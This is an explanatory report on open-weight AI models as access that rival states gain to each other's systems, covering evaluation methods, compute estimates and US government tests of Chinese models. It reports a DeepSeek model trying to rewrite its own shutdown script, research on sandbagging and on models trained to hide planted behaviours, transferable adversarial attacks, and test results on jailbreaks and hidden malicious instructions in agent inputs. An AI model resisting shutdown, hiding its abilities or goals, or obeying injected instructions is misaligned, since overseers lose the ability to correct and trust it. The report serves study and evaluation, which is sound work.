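# Open-weight AI releases as access already given to rival states

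## What does a rival hold once a lab publishes its weights?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Since early 2025, most of the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies, while the leading American companies have mostly kept their best systems on their own servers. The difference matters for diplomacy as well as business, since the United States and China compete over AI but also have reasons to discuss its dangers. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), published a few weeks before the two countries were due to open safety talks, Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University named cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control as subjects on which they could cooperate. A government in such talks would normally have to bargain for a look inside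 the other side's systems, but it can download any model whose weights a lab has published.

### Weights, and the ways of reaching them

A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, converts each token into a list of numbers, and runs these lists through many layers of multiplication and addition. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers by which the model multiplies these lists. They start as random values, and training gradually adjusts them so that the model predicts well. Training takes a great deal of text and computing power. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission,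 puts the training data of one Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 36 trillion tokens.

Most of the money goes into training, but the product is just a very large file. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an external hard drive from an electronics shop.

Developers can hand out this file or keep it, and there are degrees in between. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe a gradient that runs from models nobody outside the developer can use to models anyone may download. Three points on it matter for relations between states:

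- A *published* model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter on their own machines.
- A *hosted* model stays on the developer's servers. Outsiders reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), and receive only its output.
- An *unreleased* model, finished or still in training, serves only the developer's own staff or a few chosen partners.

The developer of a hosted model can log requests, put filters around the model, replace it overnight or cut off a user. It loses all of these controls once it publishes the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that people can copy and redistribute published weights indefinitely. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new data) at minimal cost to change its behaviour, including behaviour meant to keep it safe.

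Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and at least part of the code, so they are not open source in the full sense. Outsiders can use and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

Testers of AI systems also distinguish levels of access. With *black-box* access, a tester sees only what goes in and what comes out, and can find out whether a chatbot refuses a request for help with a nerve agent. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible words, which can help show whether the refusal was firm or the model came close to complying. With *white-box* access, the tester has the weights themselves and can inspect every intermediate calculation. The tester can also train the refusals out of the model and see what it does. Outsiders normally get black-box access to a hosted model, perhaps with some grey-box access,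 while anyone can get white-box access to a model whose weights are published.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek runs its filters on its own servers, so they do not come with the downloaded weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the evaluation group Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them. A tester who could reach only the filtered service would have recorded the lower figure.

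### Access without a treaty

When a lab publishes a model's weights, it gives every foreign government permanent white-box access to that model. No treaty provides for this access, no inspector has to travel, and the governments that benefit give nothing in return. A ministry that saved the file in July can still study it ten years later, whatever the lab or its government thinks of the release by then.

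Licences do little to limit what a rival state can do with published weights. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, while other developers set conditions. Either kind of licence would do little to deter a government that wants to take apart a rival's model in a secure building. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's earlier published models, which Chinese users allegedly put to military use although the licence forbade it.

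The value of this access is debatable. For *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) interviewed a senior engineer at Zhipu AI, the Chinese lab now known as Z.ai, who thought that publication changes little. The engineer reasoned that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten Chinese security, and that the United States, which does have it, already has stronger models of its own. This seems right about capability, but published weights also let a rival inspect the model. An American agency can't learn how a Chinese model behaves with its safeguards removed by testing a better American model, and testing the Chinese model takes far less hardware than serving it to millions of users. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, had evaluated DeepSeek's models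 by the end of 2025.

The claim needs qualifying in two respects. First, the decision to publish belongs to a company. The Chinese state does support open releases. The Wire China reports that President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, and *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the export rules China's commerce ministry proposed in October would give open-source technology automatic approval. But the labs have clearly made their own decisions. Zhipu kept its flagship closed in 2024 and changed course after seeing how the world received DeepSeek's R1 model. At Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group that makes the Qwen models, Chinese media described a dispute in January 2026 in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full and management was more concerned with API revenue. It would be a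 stretch to read such decisions as concessions by Beijing.

Second, the access covers one model but not most of the programme behind it, including the data, the abandoned experiments and whatever is in training now. Alibaba again shows how limited this access can be. In August 2026 it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first of its top-tier "Max" models to be released this way, as the Korean PyTorch forum noted in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Three months later it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was keeping this one closed. A foreign agency can study the August model's weights directly, but it can use the November model only as an ordinary customer, at $1.50 per million input tokens.

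### Who publishes and who withholds

Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, is the clearest recent case of a leading lab publishing its best work. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and described it on the Kimi website as its most capable model, with 2.8 trillion parameters and room for a million tokens of text in a single request. Within a day, K3 became the first Chinese model to top a well-known leaderboard for frontend coding (building the parts of websites that users see). It replaced Fable 5, then the most advanced model from the American company Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released with open weights.

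Moonshot offered K3 only as a hosted model for eleven days. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reported that the company uploaded the full weights to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, and that developers could then download, fine-tune and deploy K3 themselves. Any intelligence service could do the same. Moonshot also released the weights of its next flagship in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

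Meta moved away from open weights and then partly returned to them. For years it was the main exception among large American developers because it published the weights of its Llama models, with some restrictions, and many Chinese labs built their first systems on them. Version 1.1 of its newer series, Muse Spark, which Meta opened to outside developers in July 2026, was available only through an API. In October, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model. This was version 1.2 under another name, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows. It can run on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory.

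Meta already had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, when it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Muse Wonder stays proprietary, and that Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as the reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology. Wang also expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, and welcomes it. Open weights therefore give developers in the United States and China white-box access to models from each other's countries.

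DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company that made Chinese open weights famous with R1 in January 2025, may be heading for a similar division. It says it remains committed to open weights, but a policy it published on 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing it. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest published model and with the world's frontier models, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can publish a model that is weaker than the strongest published one, but a model that equals or beats it needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the frontier in any of the four areas, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with documented evidence of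 a sufficient safety margin. Foreign governments could lose white-box access to DeepSeek's models at about the point where the models interest them most.

The table gives the position of the main developers in early December 2026, with older information dated.

| Developer | What it publishes and what it withholds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (China) | Publishes, mostly under the MIT licence; V4.1 Flash 1017 came out in October 2026 | Brand and Lambert; ChinaTechNews |
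| Moonshot AI (China) | Publishes its flagships, most recently Kimi K3.1 Pro | TechNode |
| Z.ai (China) | Publishes its GLM models; GLM-4.6 shared first place among published models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in December 2025 | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Alibaba (China) | Publishes smaller models, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B in December 2026; withholds Qwen4-Max | TechNode; Stan |
| ByteDance (China) | Withholds its Doubao models (August 2026) | Cheung and Wang |
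| Meta (US) | Publishes Muse Spark Open; withholds Muse Wonder | Kitson |
| OpenAI (US) | Published gpt-oss-120b, the top-ranked American published model in December 2025; withholds the models behind ChatGPT | Meinhardt and colleagues; Luong |
| Mistral (France) | Published Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, by October 2026 | Kitson |

Both China and America have labs that publish weights and labs that withhold them. ByteDance withholds its models and Alibaba now withholds its best, while OpenAI and Meta have each published something. The countries differ in the rank of the models they publish. An American agency can download Moonshot's current flagship, but a Chinese agency can find only American models that their makers have already surpassed. At the end of 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers and vote.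 Meinhardt and colleagues warn that such rankings can be gamed, but it is hard to explain so large a gap that way.

### Why Chinese labs publish

The labs publish for reasons that have little to do with foreign governments, such as a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of the computing power of the United States, which in his view puts it two years behind. Estimates of AI investment also suggest a gap. Luong cites at least $350 billion by four American companies in 2025, against less than $40 billion by China's major cloud providers, although a Bank of America estimate for China was as high as $98 billion.

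Publishing the weights makes up for some of this. Developers around the world improve the model at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products directly to a model whose weights they hold. That matters because Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, the American market leader.

Trust abroad is another reason. In an interview that Cheung and Wang cite, Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that a Chinese company has to be open to get into the American market, since "people just don't accept your API". Customers of a hosted Chinese model send their data to the company's servers, but they can keep it in-house if they download the weights.

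Labs also publish weights to gain adoption, which they hope to turn into income later. Li described this as expanding the cake before taking a bite of it. Publication makes a lab famous, and some of the new users end up paying for its API or other services. The adoption half of this plan has worked. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. By March 2026, other people had built more than 100,000 derivative models on Qwen alone. This success also put pressure on competitors. The search company Baidu, whose chief executive had been among China's strongest advocates of proprietary models, published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

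The labs receive something for their weights, but it comes from users and customers, and the American government's access is a by-product. Luong leaves open whether China's approach reflects a real preference or an adaptation to necessity. Alibaba's conduct suggests that necessity matters a lot. It has far more money and cloud capacity than Moonshot or DeepSeek, its managers were weighing API revenue against openness as early as January 2026, and by November it was withholding its flagship model's weights. Other labs may well do the same if they start to earn as much from hosting, and no agreement obliges any of them to keep publishing.

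## What do published weights reveal, and what do they leave hidden?

A foreign agency that has downloaded a published model can examine it more closely than can most of the auditors whom AI companies invite in. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues reported that outside auditors of the leading systems then had, as far as the public knew, only black-box access and a little background, such as a summary sheet from the developer. They argued that such auditors will miss faults that someone with the weights could find. Weights do not provide what the paper calls *outside-the-box* access, which covers the training data, source code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

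A rival state is in nearly the opposite position from an auditor who works with a company's consent. It has all the weights but knows only as much of the background as the lab has chosen to write down.

### Testing in private

The developer of a hosted model can see from its logs which dangers a foreign government is testing for, and it can react. Casper and colleagues warn that the developer can then change the model's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying flaw. An agency that runs the weights on its own machines can repeat a question a million times without the developer knowing. This privacy is an advantage for an evaluator, but Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, counts it as a danger because local copies run outside the monitoring that cloud services allow.

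An agency with the weights can bypass a service's filters and remove the model's own safeguards, but testing the hosted product can still be useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of what auditors need, points out that black-box results reflect how a system behaves in practice. An agency that wants to know how a Chinese chatbot treats its users should therefore test the chatbot with its filters in place. It needs the weights to learn what the model could do if others ran it without those protections.

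Casper and colleagues discuss at length how testers search for inputs that make a model fail. With black-box access, a tester mostly has to find them by trial and error. With the weights, a tester can calculate a *gradient*, which shows how each small change in the input would shift the output, and a program can use it to find failures more directly. The inputs it finds often look like gibberish that a human tester would hardly ever think of. Some also work on models whose weights the tester doesn't have. Several of the most effective attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 began as attacks on a published model. A rival's published model may therefore help an agency probe that country's hosted models too, though the agency would have to test how well this works between any two models.

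### Finding the model's full ability

A model that scores badly on a test may lack the ability being tested, or it may have the ability but not show it, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Governments have particular reason to worry about sandbagging in a rival's model, because the developer could have trained the model to look weak.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to test whether evaluators could detect models that deliberately underperform. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran it. One team prepared five models. Two of them, both made from Meta's published Llama 3.3 70B, did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the referee confirm that they had the ability. The other three were harmless, but the team could give them odd habits,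 such as piling up double negatives, to attract suspicion.

A second team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and inspecting the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labeling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

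When the researchers trained the models on a single correct answer from the test, both sandbagging models returned to full performance. Some harmless models also improved, so the method could not reliably show which models had been sandbagging. A government agency assessing a rival's model can still use the method, because it needs to know the highest score the model can reach, not whether it was sandbagging.

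For this method to work, the evaluator needs at least one correct example of the task in question, because training on answers from a different test did not restore performance. Taylor and colleagues also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own. Even so, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) assumes that ordinary fine-tuning brings out hidden capability once someone has the weights. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the developer sees the training examples and decides which to accept.

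### Looking for hidden behaviour

Anyone who runs the weights can record the millions of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, that a model produces while processing a text. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might slant its answers to flatter its users' politics. A black-box tester can only compare the answers given to conservatives and liberals, while a white-box tester can also train a simple classifier, or *probe*, to predict the user's politics from the activations. If the probe fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics at all, which is much stronger evidence against a slant than any number of even-handed answers. An agency could use the same method to check whether a model responds differently to government officials.

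Newer experiments produced less favourable results for these tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each investigation with ten guesses about its planted behaviour.

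The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, which did not look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, these tools made the agent slightly worse, partly because noisy readings led it to pursue false leads.

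The three best tools all depend on controlling the exact text that enters the model, so their success may not count against Casper and colleagues. With one, the tester writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets it continue. Another makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the third feeds it raw text with no conversation. An ordinary chat website doesn't offer these options, and the developer of a hosted model can withhold them from its API, but a government with the weights always has them. For now, controlling the text seems more useful to an investigator than seeing the activations. That could change as the tools improve, and an agency that kept the weights can examine them again with better ones.

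Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arose by themselves. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports tests on a behaviour already in a commercial product. Alibaba's Qwen3 models hold correct information about politically sensitive subjects but learned in training to conceal it. The researchers got the most facts out by writing the start of the answer, by showing the model examples first, and by fine-tuning it for honesty. The best techniques also worked on larger published models. A language model that only read the answers spotted false ones nearly as well as any method could, and probes did about as well with less computation.

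Weights also allow direct comparisons between models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method for identifying which internal patterns two models share and which belong to only one of them. In Qwen3-8B and a small DeepSeek model built on it, the method found a pattern that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. It found one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3 8B and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The American and Chinese governments could each use such a method on the other country's models. However, the largest published models have more than a hundred times as many parameters as these.

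A lab's successive releases can show what it has been working on. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more *post-training*, the stage in which developers train a text-predicting model to carry out particular tasks. *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that the model's score on a composite index rose from about 44 to about 55 while its size stayed the same. Anyone with both sets of weights can test where the model improved. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention earlier work in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and inferred the subject of the new training more accurately than by questioning the model. Such changes are probably harder to interpret in K3.1 Pro, since Moonshot trained it on hundreds of subjects at once.

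### Measuring what the model costs to run

With a model's published weights, a rival state's agency can run the model on chips of its choice and measure how much time, memory and electricity each task takes. It can then estimate how many copies the country could keep running on the chips it has. If the model is only hosted, an outsider sees just a price, which may include a large profit or reflect a subsidy.

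The published files show how large a model is and how much memory it needs. The largest published models are *mixtures of experts*, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks, so the number of parameters in use at any moment (the *active* parameters) is much smaller than the total. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses about 104 billion per token, according to 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on a Chinese technology site. All the parameters still have to fit in memory, and they take up about 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression, which is too much for an ordinary desktop computer but not for a ministry's server room. Moonshot AI's download page for the model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes the commands for running it on one's own server.

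DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is much lighter to run. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model uses 16 billion active parameters to generate text and 8 billion to process a prompt. It also needs 890 bytes of fast memory for each token in its context, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens.

Figures like these help outsiders interpret prices. Moonshot charges $12 to read a million tokens and write another million with K3.1 Pro. Huxiu calculates that this is 16 times DeepSeek's off-peak price for the October update of V4.1-Flash and 8 times its peak price. Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter. If DeepSeek's update kept the September design, K3.1 Pro therefore does nearly nine times as much arithmetic for the same job. That would explain the whole gap at peak prices and just over half of it off-peak. The rest of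 the off-peak gap could be Moonshot's margin, DeepSeek's discount for idle machines, or costs other than arithmetic.

The measurement applies to the agency's own set-up, and a lab may serve its model with better software or worse chips. Published weights can be used on different kinds of hardware, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes retraining DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend machines. But the file doesn't show which chips the lab itself uses to run the model.

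### Estimating the training compute

Governments often judge the scale of a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training it. In the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise. The usual estimate is simple:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

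The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training performs per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The September 2026 report gives 45 trillion training tokens for V4.1-Flash. The right active parameter count for V4.1-Flash in training is 16 billion, because the model has to predict at every position rather than only read.

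- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: 6 × (16 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The published files show the number of active parameters used in each calculation. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) uses Kimi K3's released configuration to describe the model as having 93 layers and passing each token through 16 of 896 experts. The paper has no such details for a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that its developer had only previewed. The other number in each calculation, the token count, comes from the developer's report. Training adjusts the values of the weights but does not add any, so a model trained on 5 trillion tokens and one trained on 50 trillion can have files of exactly the same size and shape.

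Published weights don't show how many tokens a model was trained on, and that number can determine whether the model crosses a legal threshold. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would have reached the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 16 trillion training tokens. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek reported for V3, training took an estimated 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. If it used as many as V4.1-Flash, the estimate is 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over it.

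A model's performance is an unreliable guide to how much computation went into training it, because better design and better data can substitute for computation. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash roughly matches that of the larger V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a quarter of the active parameters.

Even honestly reported token counts can give a misleading comparison of how much text two labs used, because each developer has its own way of cutting text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on another recent model, states that its 12.5 trillion tokens would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the other systems it was compared with. This doesn't affect the formula, which needs the developer's own count. But the formula leaves out post-training, so it gives the same result for K3 and K3.1 Pro, although Moonshot AI says K3.1 Pro received substantially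 more post-training compute. Estimates based on pre-training alone will fall further short as labs put more of their computing power into post-training.

### What stays with the lab

Most of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box information stays with the lab. So do the plans and resources that a rival government would most like to know about:

- The training data and code may be where a lab's real advantage lies. DeepSeek writes that its post-training of V4.1-Flash used no new algorithms and that all the substantive changes were in the data, which automated systems produced in large quantities. A rival can download the result of that work but not the systems.
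- Labs save copies of a model during training, known as checkpoints. These would show when a dangerous ability appeared, and whether a later stage removed it or merely covered it up. A release usually contains the finished model and sometimes the base version, but not the long series in between.
- Failed and abandoned runs leave no trace in the published file. The formula counts the arithmetic for one successful run, and a lab may have spent much more on experiments before it.
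- The tools around a model can matter as much as the model. Software that lets it search, run programs or divide work among several copies affects what it can accomplish, and labs may keep their best versions for themselves.
- The number of chips does not follow from the training compute. If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the V4.1-Flash estimate amounts to about 125,000 days of work for one chip. A thousand chips would finish in about four months and five thousand in 25 days.
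- A lab's own use of its models is invisible from outside. A published model might be writing half of the code for its successor, or none of it.
- The next model is missing too. Huxiu reports that Moonshot is working on a cheaper Flash version and plans a flagship with still more parameters. Foreign governments can learn this from journalists or from their own intelligence services, but not from K3.1 Pro.

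### Is the published model the one the lab uses?

Moonshot hosted K3.1 Pro for nearly two weeks before publishing the weights. During that time, Maier (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures. Outsiders can now check them. They can also compare the published weights with the hosted service by sending both the same prompts and measuring how often the answers, or the probabilities behind them, agree. Small differences would be inconclusive, because chips that add numbers in a different order round them differently. Large differences could come from different weights, a compressed copy, hidden instructions or a filter, and finding out which would take more work.

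One set of weights can appear under several names or settings. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, which is V4-Pro set to its maximum reasoning effort. Moonshot sells a "Highspeed" version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times faster. A government that quotes a score for a rival's model needs to state the setting too, or it may compare one country's model at high reasoning effort with another's at low effort.

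A lab may also shape a model for publication. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed data about hacking from K3.1 Pro's training before it released the weights. Maier adds that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, and deliberately reduced it. This seems a sensible precaution, and nothing suggests that Moonshot kept a more dangerous version. But it complicates a foreign evaluator's job, because a poor hacking result would partly reflect Moonshot's decision about what to publish and would be weak evidence of what Moonshot could build. As labs become more careful about publication, their published models will show less about the abilities that worry governments most.

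### What a rival can conclude

Published weights are most useful for proving that a capability or behavior exists. If an American agency runs K3.1 Pro and it completes a task, the agency knows, without relying on Moonshot's word, that at least one Chinese lab can build a model that does so. The agency can also establish what the task costs on its own hardware, or that a model conceals facts it has learned. Each result sets a minimum for China's ability on the day of publication. Its actual ability may be a good deal higher, since the lab has been working on its next model and other labs publish nothing.

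A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds something. On the hardest models that Sheshadri and colleagues built, investigators found the planted behaviour in only 22.2% of runs, averaged across the tools, even with ten guesses. A government that finds no secret loyalty in a rival's model therefore can't rule one out, because its current tools may have missed it.

Statements about how the lab made the model depend partly on trust. For example, an estimate of training compute is only as accurate as the reported token count, and a government that cites such an estimate in negotiations should disclose that dependence. If the other side disputes the estimate, the two sides cannot resolve the disagreement by examining the weights.

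Published models, however many there are, cannot show that a lab has nothing stronger, that it has dropped a line of research or that a country has kept its training below an agreed limit. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors under a treaty on large-scale AI would have to check both that each side's declared uses of computing power follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Published weights help with part of the first task, because anyone can test whether a declared model has the properties its developer claims. For the second, inspectors would need to account for data centres and chips, including any that the other side has not declared.

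## What have governments done with their rivals' published models?

In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that American testers were examining DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months, the official says, because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. By August 2026, CAISI had published five reports on Chinese models, the last jointly with UK AISI. Nearly everything in these reports comes from giving the models tasks and grading their answers.

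### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

The first report, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also did work of similar quality at 35% less cost on average.

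The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI built agents, programs that use a model to carry out a job by itself, and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to obey those instructions as agents running on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

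TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the testers ran the weights locally rather than through the vendors' APIs. The 94% figure therefore describes the model without the filters on DeepSeek's servers, and may overstate how easily someone could misuse the company's website. GPT-5 and Opus 4 have no public weights, so CAISI must have accessed them another way, and part of the gap could come from protections on the American companies' servers.

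The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The DeepSeek copies were downloaded and run locally without outside filters, so the slant has to be in the models themselves.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed in November. CAISI (2025) judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40.0%, the same as V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On one mathematics test it scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. It agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, roughly as many as R1-0528, and with 7% in English. These figures don't fit well with the claim in Just Security that alignment with the party deepens with every new Chinese model.

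CAISI does not state how it accessed K2 Thinking. It probably ran a local copy, since the model was open-weight and the report refers readers to the methods of the DeepSeek evaluation.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

The best-known figure from this work, that China is about eight months behind, comes from CAISI (2026), which evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud chips that it controlled and tested it on nine benchmarks in five domains.

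| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (non-public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
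| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

An average of these percentages would not mean much, since the tests differ so much in difficulty. CAISI instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. The models are the students and the tasks are the questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

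P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the results. For this report, those results came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Each of the five domains counts equally, and so does each benchmark within a domain.

CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

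Finally, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and fits a straight line through each country's leading models. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or the time between the release of a Chinese model and that of the American model that had reached the same level earlier. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

A lag measured in months is easy to understand, but it depends on both the size of the gap in ability and the speed of American progress. If V4 Pro in April 2026 was level with GPT-5, the best public American models had gained about 460 points in eight months. Had they improved at half that rate, the same gap would have been sixteen months. China could therefore fall further behind in ability while its lag in months shrinks, because American models are improving faster.

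### Is eight months right?

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. In the table, V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on the first three tests and by no more than 7 on the other six. It beats Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and on all three mathematics tests. A developer who reported mostly tests like the last six would find hardly any lag.

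Two of the three tests with large gaps are not public, so outsiders, including DeepSeek, can't check them properly. CAISI argues that public questions leak into training data, which makes a model that has seen the answers look better than it is. It also chose its benchmarks before it had the results. This defence seems sound, though readers still have to take PortBench largely on trust. Secrecy can't account for the whole lag, because the largest gap is on hacking exercises built on a public collection, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score there from a subset of the tasks. The mathematics tests are too easy to separate the models, which all score above 90%.

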